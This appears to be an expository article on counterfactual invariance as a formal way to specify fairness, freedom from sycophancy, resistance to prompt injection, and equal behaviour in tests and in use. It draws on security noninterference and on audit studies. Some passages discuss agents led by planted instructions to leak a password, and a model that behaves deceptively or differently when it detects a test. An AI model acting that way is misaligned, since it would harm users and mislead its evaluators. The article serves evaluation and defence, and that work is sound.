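# Counterfactual invariance as a way to specify alignment properties

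## What does it mean for a model's output to be unaffected by something?

Counterfactual invariance is the requirement that a system's output stay the same whatever the value of some chosen factor. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to define properties such as the fair treatment of job applicants, or a readiness to tell users things they would rather not hear. Suppose a tester asks a language model the same multiple-choice question, with options A to D, many times, each time in a fresh conversation. The model picks B in 40% of the conversations. The tester then adds "I think the answer is B" to the question and repeats the series, and the model picks B in 70% of them. The added sentence contains no argument or fact about the subject, but the answers have shifted towards B, so the user's opinion affects the output.

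### Outputs as probabilities

The influence shows up in percentages because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes such a model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Each prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over all possible responses. The responses that pick B have a total probability of about 0.40 for the plain question and about 0.70 for the question with the opinion attached.

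This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get a different answer on each attempt. Setting a parameter called the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Even then, the interfaces that programs use to call these models do not reliably return the same response. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, examines why.

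A prompt is all the text a model receives before it begins to respond, and several parties may have written it. The developer of an application supplies standing instructions, the user types a message, and the application may add web pages, emails or files for the model to work on. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. How the model should treat a sentence can depend heavily on who wrote it. A developer who puts "The answer is B" in an answer key for marking homework wants the model to rely on it. The same words in a user's message may be a guess, and on a web page they may be an attempt to mislead.

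### Changing one thing

To establish that the opinion caused the shift towards B, the tester has to intervene, which means changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Records of ordinary use are not enough, because users who volunteer an opinion may ask easier questions than users who do not, or may speak up mainly when they are right. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in product reviews. If books attract warmer reviews than other goods, and people who buy books also click "helpful" more readily, then warm reviews will get more helpful votes even if the warmth has no effect. Rewriting a review in a cooler tone, and changing nothing else, would separate the effect of tone from the effect of the product.

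The *excluded factor* is the thing that the output must not depend on, in this case the user's stated opinion. A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ only in the excluded factor, as far as the tester can arrange. Adding "I think the answer is B" to only one prompt, for example, also makes that prompt longer and adds another mention of the letter B. A more closely matched pair might use "I think the answer is B" in one prompt and "I think the answer is C" in the other.

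The *observed outcome* is the feature of the output that must stay fixed. Here it is the choice of letter, and the wording around the letter may vary. The outcome takes more care to define for open-ended responses. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare responses to prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They look for similar conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone rather than identical text, since names and pronouns will differ harmlessly.

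A test's ability to detect an influence also depends on what the tester observes. Suppose the model replies with a single letter, and the user's remark raises the probability of B from 40% to 70%. Without the remark, A, C and D each have a probability of 20%, so at temperature zero the model answers B with or without it. A tester who recorded only the answers would miss the change in probability.

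Four properties that people want from AI systems fit the same sentence, with a different excluded factor in each:

- A decision about a person should not change when the person's race or sex changes (fairness).
- An AI system's actions should not change when a stranger changes the instructions hidden in a document that the system reads (resistance to prompt injection).
- The answer to a question should not change when the opinion that the user has voiced changes (freedom from sycophancy).
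- A model's conduct should not change when the signs that someone is testing it change (equal behaviour in tests and in use).

### Where the idea came from

Social scientists used counterfactual pairs of people long before anyone made such pairs from prompts. In 1967 the British research institute Political and Economic Planning sent matched testers to apply for jobs at firms that Commonwealth migrants had accused of discrimination. Heath (2019), in *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*, reports that 15 of 40 white testers received a job offer or an invitation to apply, as did 10 of 40 Hungarian testers and 1 of 40 West Indian or Asian testers. Because the institute tested only firms that already faced complaints, these results can't be taken as rates for British employers in general. They helped persuade the government that it needed the broader Race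 Relations Act of 1968.

Two years after that first study, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the testers with pairs of written applications. *An Experimental Investigation of Age Discrimination in the English Labor Market* (Riach and Rich, 2007) explains that this design holds education, qualifications, skills and experience constant, so that only race or sex distinguishes the two applicants. Experimenters also alternate the two résumés between the applicants so that a slightly better résumé doesn't always favour the same group. Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring* describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés in 2001 and 2002 in response to 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They varied the name at the top, from which an employer might infer the applicant's race.

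Researchers went to this trouble because asking people about their conduct had proved unreliable. Riach and Rich recall La Piere's 1934 study, in which all but one of 241 American hotels and restaurants admitted a Chinese couple travelling with him. When he sent the same establishments a questionnaire six months later, over 90% replied that they would not accept Chinese guests. Asking a language model whether a user's opinion sways it may be a similarly poor substitute for running it on two prompts that differ only in that opinion.

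Computer security has a requirement of the same form, called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for a machine that many users share, some of whom should learn nothing about what others do. One group of users, working with a certain set of commands, does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does with those commands affects what the second group can see. Their test compares two runs of the machine from its initial state, one with a full sequence of users' commands and one with the first group's uses of the restricted commands deleted. Every member of the second group must see the same output after both runs, for every possible sequence. In one of their examples, the restricted commands create, write, modify or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a given user, and the file did not exist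 at the start, the machine will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

Earlier definitions of security mostly described a mechanism, namely rules about who may access what. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, objects that a designer can satisfy such rules and produce an obviously insecure system. Noninterference specifies only the policy, not the mechanism for enforcing it. This is attractive for language models because their developers do not write the rules that connect a prompt to a response, and so have no access rules to inspect.

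Goguen and Meseguer's machine always gives the same output after the same commands, but a language model does not. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) illustrates why this matters with a small formal model of conference-reviewing software. Reviewers may know everything about the articles assigned to them but should learn nothing about the others. When the editor always adopts the most favourable recommendation an article has received, an automated check with up to three reviewers and three articles finds no violation of noninterference. When the editor picks arbitrarily among the recommendations, the check immediately finds a violation, because two runs with identical reviews can end in different decisions. Randomness alone breaks the strict condition, even though no secret has leaked. A usable version for language models therefore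 has to compare the probabilities of answers, such as 40% with 70%, instead of individual sampled answers.

### Testing without an answer key

In the multiple-choice example, the tester doesn't need to know whether B is correct, because a shift from 40% to 70% shows the influence of the user's opinion either way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the same kind of comparison to find faults in programs whose output is hard to verify. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. For a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as the original problem. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, swapping the start and the destination must leave the shortest distance unchanged. The distance is the observed outcome here, and the route is free to vary. The paper describes a faulty program that reports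 a distance of 34 between two points of a small network. Running the query backwards, and running it again in two separate legs, exposes the fault without anyone working out the true distance.

The method suits any system whose exact expected behaviour is, as *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) puts it, difficult to specify. This applies to much of what people ask of language models, since there is no single correct letter of condolence or piece of career advice.

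In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied these tests to text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They replaced one place name with another in tweets addressed to airlines, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", and counted how often a commercial service changed its classification of the tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Google's service failed on 20.8% of these tests, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. Changing a person's name instead produced failure rates of 15.1%, 9.1% and 2.4%, respectively. The services date from 2019, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the procedure still has the advantage that nobody needs to label the tweets first.

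*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. A reader can tell from this one pair that something is wrong, without settling on a definition of toxicity. Veitch and colleagues later used the term counterfactual invariance for the general condition that a model passes all tests of this kind. In their example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change a judgement of sentiment.

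Because the test does not use correct answers, a match does not show that the model is right. A model that chose B for every question would be perfectly invariant to the user's opinion but useless as a source of answers. A mismatch, in turn, does not show which of the two answers is wrong. If B is correct, the user's remark moved the model from a wrong answer to the right one.

The comparison also doesn't determine which factors an output should ignore. Goguen and Meseguer held that someone must first find out what security a particular community needs, and that only the final verification is purely mathematical. With text, the answer can differ from one sentence to the next. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently, and forcing equal scores could harm the more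 vulnerable group. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of their roughly 2,500 pairs by whether the demographic information affects what a correct response requires. In the opening example, too, "I think the answer is B" is evidence if the user is a specialist in the subject, and a model that ignored it would be discarding information.

It is also hard to check whether a model meets the requirement. Veitch and colleagues note that the definition concerns inputs that never occur in ordinary data. For example, a website has the review that a customer wrote, but not the one the same customer would have written in a different mood. Testing is easier with language models because testers can write both prompts and run the same model on each from the same starting point, which no experimenter could do with an employer. But the requirement covers every prompt that anyone might write, and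 testers can try only some of them, with a limited number of samples for each. Some factors also cannot be varied alone. Riach and Rich had this problem when they studied age, because a 47-year-old waiter inevitably has a longer working history than a 27-year-old one, and matching résumés carefully cannot remove the difference. It is therefore unclear how much a finite set of imperfect pairs can establish about a model's dependence on the excluded factor.

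## How is the requirement written down precisely?

Noninterference can be written as a condition on any two runs of a system. Call an input or output *low* if an ordinary user may see it and *high* if it is secret. Two runs with the same low inputs must have the same low outputs, however much their high inputs differ. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) states the condition for a program with a low variable L:

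For all runs r and s: if L(start of r) = L(start of s), then L(end of r) = L(end of s).

For example, a payroll program may show every employee how many people the company employs. Doing so satisfies the condition with respect to salaries, since changing a salary does not change that number.

### Why one run is never enough

A log of a single run cannot show a violation of noninterference. Suppose a program holds a secret bit set to 1 and prints 1. It may be printing the secret, or it may print 1 regardless of the secret. Only another run, with the secret set to 0, can distinguish these cases.

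Other security rules are easier to check. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. One log with a file read followed by a network write proves that the system broke the rule. They call this kind of rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. They call a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce a *hyperproperty*. *Hypercontracts* (2021) classifies noninterference as a "2-safety" hyperproperty, which means a tester needs at least two runs to refute it.

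The same limit applies to language models. If a user suggests a wrong answer and the model agrees, the transcript does not prove that the suggestion had any effect, because the model might have given that answer anyway. A developer can sometimes substitute a stricter trace property, such as a ban on sending email after reading any web page. Monitoring software can enforce the ban by watching a single run, but it will also block emails the user wanted.

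Random systems need a different condition, as Macedo and Pacheco's conference software showed. Security researchers have one called generalized noninterference. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) defines it as requiring that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the high inputs of one with the low inputs and outputs of the other. Anything a low user sees must therefore be *possible* whatever the secret is.

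Requiring only that the set of possible outputs stay the same is too weak for language models. Standard sampling gives every token at least a small probability, so every answer is possible after every prompt. A model would therefore pass even if stating the user's opinion raised its probability of agreeing from 40% to 70%. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But if it chooses each option a third of the time, its output matches the secret in two runs out of three, so an observer learns a good deal about the secret.

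### Fixed predictors and random ones

Machine-learning researchers usually start from the definition that Veitch and colleagues gave for predictors. Let Z be the excluded factor, X the input and f the predictor. X(z) is the input that would have occurred if Z had been set to z and everything else left alone. Counterfactual invariance then requires that, whichever two values z and z′ one compares,

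f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only in cases whose total probability is zero. In one example, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should leave the prediction unchanged for each review, not merely on average over many reviews.

The function f always returns the same prediction for the same input. For a system with random output, one can require equal probabilities instead. If Y(z) is the output when the factor is set to z, the distributional version is

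P(Y(z) = y) = P(Y(z′) = y) for every outcome y and all values z and z′.

In the multiple-choice example, this means that the model must choose B just as often with the user's remark as without it.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a coin toss to show how much the two versions can differ. Let Z be 0 or 1, and let U be the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The output Y is Z + U modulo 2, so 1 + 1 gives 0.

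| Coin U | Output if Z = 0 | Output if Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever Z is, and the distributional condition holds exactly. But the two outputs differ in every row, so changing Z always changes Y for a given toss, and the probability that Y(0) equals Y(1) is zero.

Suppose Z is an applicant's group and Y = 1 means an interview. Both groups get interviews at the same rate, but for every applicant, the same coin toss would have produced the opposite result for a member of the other group. Whether applicants have a grievance depends on whether the toss counts as a fixed fact about their case or as luck that would have been redrawn. Fawkes and Evans prove that the pointwise version, which compares individual outcomes, always implies the distributional one. The distributional version implies the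 pointwise one only if its probabilities are also conditional on the outcome that actually occurred. If Y was 1, it must be certain that Y would still have been 1 under the other value of Z.

### Pairing two random answers

The pointwise version poses a problem for language models, because "the model would have answered C without the remark" is a claim about a pair of answers, one given with the remark and one without. The model gives a probability for each answer to each prompt separately, but not a joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of answers.

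Take the opening example again, and suppose the remark lowers A, C and D equally:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| With "I think the answer is B" | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

If the software draws the two answers independently, they match 34% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 for B, plus 0.2 × 0.1 for each of the others). Linking the two draws in other ways can produce any match rate from 10% to 70% without changing any number in the table.

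Counting mismatches between independent draws can also mislead a tester. Two independent answers to the plain question match only 28% of the time, compared with 34% for the pair in which the remark has a large effect. A tester who relied on the mismatch count might conclude that adding the remark made the answers more stable.

Whoever writes the requirement has to decide how the two draws share their randomness, which statisticians call choosing a coupling. A common choice uses the Gumbel-max trick. The software adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's probability, then picks the option with the largest total. Each option is picked with exactly its intended probability. To couple the draws for two prompts, the software uses the same random numbers for both.

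In the example, the remark makes B more likely relative to every other option, so each draw that gave B for the plain question still gives B. The answers match in 70% of draws and switch from A, C or D to B in the other 30%. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) shows that, in general, sharing Gumbel noise makes the outcomes match with a probability of at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). Here d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. No coupling can make the outcomes match with a probability above 1 − d. In the example d is 0.3, so the guaranteed minimum is about 54% and the maximum is 70%.

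This coupling is easy to apply. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already works this way, so two runs only need the same random seed. They compared different models on the same prompt, rather than one model on different prompts, and reached the same conclusions on standard benchmarks with up to 75% fewer samples. Coupling changes which outputs are paired but not each model's own output distribution. It is less effective for long responses to different prompts, because once the two responses differ by a token, the model is continuing different texts, and shared noise may no longer keep them similar.

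Gumbel noise is still a choice, and another sampler can give a different answer to the same counterfactual question even when both give exactly the percentages in the table. Suppose the software stacks the four probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, in the order A to D, and picks the option whose interval contains a random number. Reusing that number for both prompts makes the answers match in 60% of draws rather than 70%. In 10% of draws, the remark in favour of B changes the answer from D to C.

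Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that two causal models of a system can agree on the results of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. They defend the Gumbel version as simple and long used in models of human choice, but acknowledge other natural options. In proofs about AI agents, Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes this choice by assuming that the two runs share a random seed.

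The distributional version is therefore the better default for language models. A developer could replace one sampler with the other and change the result of a pointwise test without changing the probability of any answer. The pointwise version is better for deterministic systems and for claims about how one recorded draw would have turned out.

### How much change is acceptable

Learned systems rarely give exactly equal probabilities for two different prompts. Demir and colleagues accordingly require only approximate equality:

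P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h.

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, and H extracts the observed outcome from the response Y. Making "approximately" precise requires a distance between distributions and a tolerance, ε (epsilon).

The same tolerance can be strict or lax depending on which distance measure is used. In the multiple-choice example, the total variation distance is 0.30. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, also runs from 0 to 1 but is only about 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.1, the model therefore fails under total variation distance but passes under Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) also considers the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. The flip rate doesn't capture shifts in probability that leave the preferred answer the same.

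A specification must also say whether the limit applies to each case or to an average. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the evaluation differential on a task x as

ED(x) = P_T(x) − P_D(x),

where P_T(x) is the average score for some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D(x) is the average score in contexts like ordinary use. Averaging ED(x) over tasks gives a figure for a whole benchmark. Because the differences have signs, they can cancel. If a model refuses 30 percentage points more often under test on half of the tasks, and 30 points less often on the other half, the average differential is zero. Averaging the sizes of the differences would give 30 points.

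Even an average of sizes is of little use against an attacker. Suppose that one document in a thousand makes an AI agent leak a password every time, and the rest have no effect. The average effect is 0.1 percentage points, but an attacker who finds the harmful document can use it every time. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, therefore state their condition for every attacker with realistic computing power:

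|P(Bad | O) − P(Bad | O₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

O is the untrusted text the attacker supplies, O₀ is a harmless counterpart, and Bad is the event that the agent does something forbidden. The probabilities are averages over a chosen set of ordinary tasks, so the condition covers the worst attacker but not the worst task.

### Influence that the specification allows

The function L in that condition specifies the *permitted dependence*. A summary has to depend on the document, so L might be the document's legitimate content. The condition then applies only to pairs of texts that have the same legitimate content, where one also contains an attack.

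The choice of L can make the requirement trivial or impossible. If L includes every word of the document, only identical texts are compared, so every agent passes. If L includes nothing, an attacker's document must have no more effect on the forbidden event than any harmless document. That may be reasonable when the forbidden event is a password leak, but if the observed outcome were the summary itself, no useful summariser could pass. Between these extremes, someone has to decide whether "Please call Anna before Friday" is information for the summary, an instruction to the agent, or both.

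Security researchers call a deliberate exception of this kind *declassification*. Dongol describes an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. Plain noninterference would reject this assistant because its replies depend on the user's private calendar. A declassification policy can allow that disclosure, but someone must write a policy for each task. This is a considerable burden for a general-purpose assistant because its developer can't list its tasks in advance.

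### One schema for the four properties

All of these definitions can be written in one form. Let z and z′ be two values of the excluded factor, c everything held fixed, and h(Y) the observed outcome. For every allowed choice of c, z and z′, or on average over them, require

distance between P(h(Y) | c, z) and P(h(Y) | c, z′) ≤ ε.

The permitted dependence determines which pairs z and z′ the requirement covers. If the predictor is fixed, the outcome is its prediction, and the tolerance is zero, the schema becomes Veitch and colleagues' definition, apart from the exceptions of probability zero. If the system is deterministic and the outcome is what the low user sees, the schema becomes noninterference.

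Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a broader form. They choose a relation R between prompts and a relation S between responses, and score each set of responses with

φ = 0 if S holds or R does not, and φ = −1 otherwise.

The aim is to maximize the average of φ. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts have the same meaning but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the two responses have the same meaning. Other choices of R and S can express requirements that are not invariances. For example, if two statements contradict each other, a model that labels one true should label the other false.

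Their form allows more relations than the schema above, but it treats randomness differently. The sycophancy score compares two separately sampled answers, one to each prompt. In the multiple-choice example, its average is −0.66, since the answers match 34% of the time. If the remark had no effect, the average would fall to −0.72. The model can reach 0 only by always giving the same answer to both prompts, so the score rewards certainty as well as invariance. That may be desirable for arithmetic, but not for suggesting a cat's name. A version of φ that sampled many answers to each prompt could compare their frequencies instead. Pres and colleagues recognise that a model may also avoid inconsistency by giving overly cautious answers, and they recommend combining the score with ordinary training for helpfulness.

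The table below gives one way to complete the schema for each of the four properties. The injection column follows Alpay and Alpay, and the column on tests follows Vishwarupe and colleagues.

| | Fairness in hiring | Resistance to prompt injection | Freedom from sycophancy | Equal behaviour in tests and in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded factor | Applicant's race or sex | Instructions in untrusted text | User's stated opinion | Signs of a test |
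| Allowed interventions | Change the name, pronouns or stated sex | Insert any text that an attacker could write | Add, remove or reverse the opinion | Replace test-like framing with ordinary framing |
| Held fixed | Qualifications, experience and the job | User's request and developer's instructions | The question and the evidence | The task |
| Observed outcome | Invitation or rejection | Whether a forbidden action occurs | Answer chosen | Score for a behaviour, such as refusal |
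| Distance | Difference in the probability of an invitation | Difference in the probability of the action | Total variation distance | Difference in average score |
| Tolerance | Close to zero | Depends on the harm the action could do | No more than a paraphrase causes | Less than the margin by which the model passed |
| Quantifier | Every applicant | Every feasible attacker | Average over questions | Average over tasks and contexts |
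| Permitted dependence | Genuine requirements of the job | Legitimate content of the text | Facts and arguments the user gives | Real differences in what the task requires |

Many of these entries are open to dispute. An average over questions may suit a trivia assistant, but a medical one might need a limit for each question. The tolerance can also apply in only one direction. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 5% of test runs and the acceptable limit in deployment is 10%. The rate could then rise by up to five percentage points in deployment, or fall by any amount, without exceeding the limit.

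The rule for scoring the outcome must be the same on both sides of the comparison. Vishwarupe and colleagues require that an identical response get an identical score in both contexts, unless the context is part of what the tester is scoring. Without this requirement, a grader that becomes more lenient when a prompt looks like a test could produce different scores even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

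### Changing the world and changing the text

The row for allowed interventions covers two very different operations. One is to imagine a world in which this applicant had been of another race. The other is to edit a string, for instance by replacing the name at the top of a résumé.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define their criterion in terms of different worlds. For a person with protected attribute A = a and other features X = x, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

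P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′. The arrow means setting the attribute to that value and letting the consequences follow. To compute the right-hand side, one needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from the attribute and from the person's background. One uses the person's actual features to infer the background, changes the attribute, recalculates the features, and runs the predictor on the result.

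Suppose discrimination by past employers has deprived each member of one group of two years of experience. An applicant from that group has three years, so the model implies that she would have had five if she had belonged to the other group. A text edit changes her name and leaves "three years" in place. A hiring system that bases its score only on years of experience passes the text test because the edit doesn't change the score, but it fails the world test because the counterfactual applicant has five years and so gets a different score.

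*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the equations give the phrase "what if the race of the individual had been different" a usable meaning. But someone has to supply the equations, and people may disagree about them. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. For example, a world in which an employer misperceives an applicant's race differs from one in which she grew up in a different family. If the attribute affects every feature, the world version may leave almost nothing to predict from, and Fawkes and Evans prove that in most such models only constant predictors satisfy it.

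A text edit needs no such model, because for a given language model and settings, both strings are valid inputs and each has a definite distribution of responses. Demir and colleagues build their pairs this way, by inserting two demographic descriptions into the same template. However, the difference between the responses may not represent an effect of race or gender. Yang and colleagues note that an edit may be unambiguous as a change of tokens while its meaning remains unclear, since it also changes word frequencies, grammar and associations.

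*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, shows that a single attribute can be edited in several ways. Its main test changes both the patient's stated gender and first name. Another changes only the gender, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", which gives a man a name usually given to women. A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black female name, to measure the effect of changing the name alone. The audit excluded 22 case descriptions from its comparisons because they involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate complaints, where swapping the gender would make the patient implausible.

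Swapping even one word can change several features of a model's input. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) examines a type of search system that compares a query with documents token by token. Of the 60 names in the audit, 44 split into more than one token, so exchanging two names can change the number of tokens as well as the implied race or gender. Replacing a name with an invented string also removes a recognisable name, so it isn't a neutral control.

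The gap between editing a text and changing the world it describes matters less for some properties than for others. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page acts by changing text, so a test that inserts the same instructions performs the intervention being studied. Similarly, a test can directly change the opinion a user states, but not what the user privately believes. When the requirement is that a model behave the same in tests and in use, the relevant fact is whether a test is taking place. An edit can change only the signs of a test, and the tester may overlook some of them. The gap is widest for fairness, because a person's race or sex can affect much of what a truthful résumé says, and swapping the name leaves all of that unchanged.

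## When should a decision not change with a person's race or sex?

A decision about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been just as likely had that person belonged to another group. Hiding race and sex from the system does not guarantee this, and *Counterfactual Fairness* gives an example in which hiding race causes the unfairness. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour without taking race into account, it overcharges that group.

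Suppose the preference for red is X = αA + βU, where A is the driver's group and U is aggressiveness, and the accident risk is γU. A prediction from X alone changes with A. A prediction from both X and A can subtract the group's contribution:

(γ/β)(X − αA) = γU.

The insurer therefore needs to know a driver's race in order to keep race from affecting the price.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that race or sex does not influence. Few such features exist in hiring or university admissions, because race and sex can affect people's schooling, their grades and what they apply for. People disagree about which of these influences are unfair, and a well-known set of admissions figures shows why.

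### The Berkeley admissions figures

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications to its 101 graduate departments. It admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). When Bickel and colleagues examined the departments separately in 1975, they found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

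An invented university with two departments reproduces the pattern. Each department admits men and women at the same rate.

| | Department 1 | Department 2 | Overall admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate for either sex | 50% | 20% | |
| Share of men applying there | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| Share of women applying there | 50% | 50% | 35% |

The *total effect* of sex is the change in the chance of admission when an applicant's sex changes along with everything it influences, including the choice of department. In this example it is 9 percentage points. The *direct effect* is the change when the sex listed on the application changes but the applicant still applies to the same department, and here it is zero. The basic version of counterfactual fairness concerns the total effect, so this university violates it even though neither department treats men and women differently.

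For women, the direct effect of being recorded as a man is

Σ [P(admitted | man, d) − P(admitted | woman, d)] × P(d | woman),

summed over departments d. Because this is an average, opposite biases can cancel. If department 1 favoured men by 10 points and department 2 favoured women by 10 points, the direct effect would still be zero, since half of the women apply to each. An investigator therefore has to look at each department as well as the sum.

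A department may discriminate even if it admits men and women at equal rates. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out that some unrecorded factor might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Suppose only exceptionally well-prepared women apply to engineering, while men of all abilities do. Equal admission rates would then mean that the department was holding women to a higher standard.

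Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such a hidden factor. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, the admissions data must satisfy certain inequalities, whatever the hidden factor is. A violation is therefore evidence that sex affects admission directly, but data can satisfy the inequalities even when there is a direct effect.

### Choosing the acceptable routes

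Path-specific fairness lets whoever writes the requirement allow influence along some routes and prohibit it along others. The allowed routes are the permitted dependences described earlier. If the route from sex through department to admission is allowed, the invented university meets the requirement.

*Counterfactual Fairness* defends this verdict by arguing that applicants control which course they choose. But Bickel and colleagues attributed the pattern at Berkeley to biases in society. If schools had steered girls away from mathematics, an applicant's choice of department would partly reflect that treatment, and one could reasonably deny that the choice was free. We cannot tell from the admissions data whether a university should compensate for such treatment.

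*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar choice about race. An admissions committee might accept the influence of race on how well prepared applicants are for college, but reject its influence on test scores through unequal access to coaching. It might also consider race directly as part of an affirmative action policy. Each choice produces a different requirement from the same causal diagram.

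American employment law makes a comparable distinction. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) explains that once a plaintiff has shown unequal outcomes between groups, the employer can respond that job-related criteria produced them. The paper applies this idea to language models that score résumés. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses varied with race and gender roughly as they do among American workers. They then estimated how much of each gap in scores arose through qualifications and how much through names and addresses, which they treated as unacceptable proxies.

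In 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, the attribute affected scores both directly and indirectly. In six others, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed a problem.

The estimates of direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found such effects in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé neither stated the applicant's race or gender nor included a photograph. A model can respond only to what it receives, so if it guesses gender from a name, the effect should count as part of the name route. The estimation method merges categories when a variable has very many, which may have left some of the influence of names in the direct estimate. Yu and colleagues have also not yet checked their method on models deliberately given a known bias.

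### Is it just a demand for equal selection rates?

*Demographic parity* requires a system to select the same proportion of each group. It needs no causal model, and critics often call it crude because a system can satisfy it while treating individuals badly. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness, a more elaborate definition, is much the same.

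They first argue that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background traits that the protected attribute does not influence. If those traits have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions will too, and the selection rates will match. They then start with any predictor that has equal selection rates and define each person's background trait as the predictor's output for that person. Changing the person's sex in this model doesn't change the trait, so the prediction stays the same and the predictor is counterfactually fair.

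Ricardo Silva, who helped to write the original definition, rejects the second half. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that calling a number a background trait does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person's test score is above or below the average for their own group. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. (One of the simple algorithms that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend rescales scores in nearly the same way.)

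For a woman who scored two standard deviations above the average for women, whether the prediction is counterfactually fair depends on how she would have scored as a man. That depends in turn on ρ, the correlation between the scores that the same person would get in the two groups. If ρ is 1, she would also have been two standard deviations above the average for men, and the prediction would not change. If ρ is 0.5, she would on average have been only one standard deviation above it. If ρ is 0, her actual score gives no information about how she would have scored as a man. Nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man, so no data can determine ρ. In the coin toss that Fawkes and Evans describe, the groups likewise have equal rates, but every individual would get a different result in the other group.

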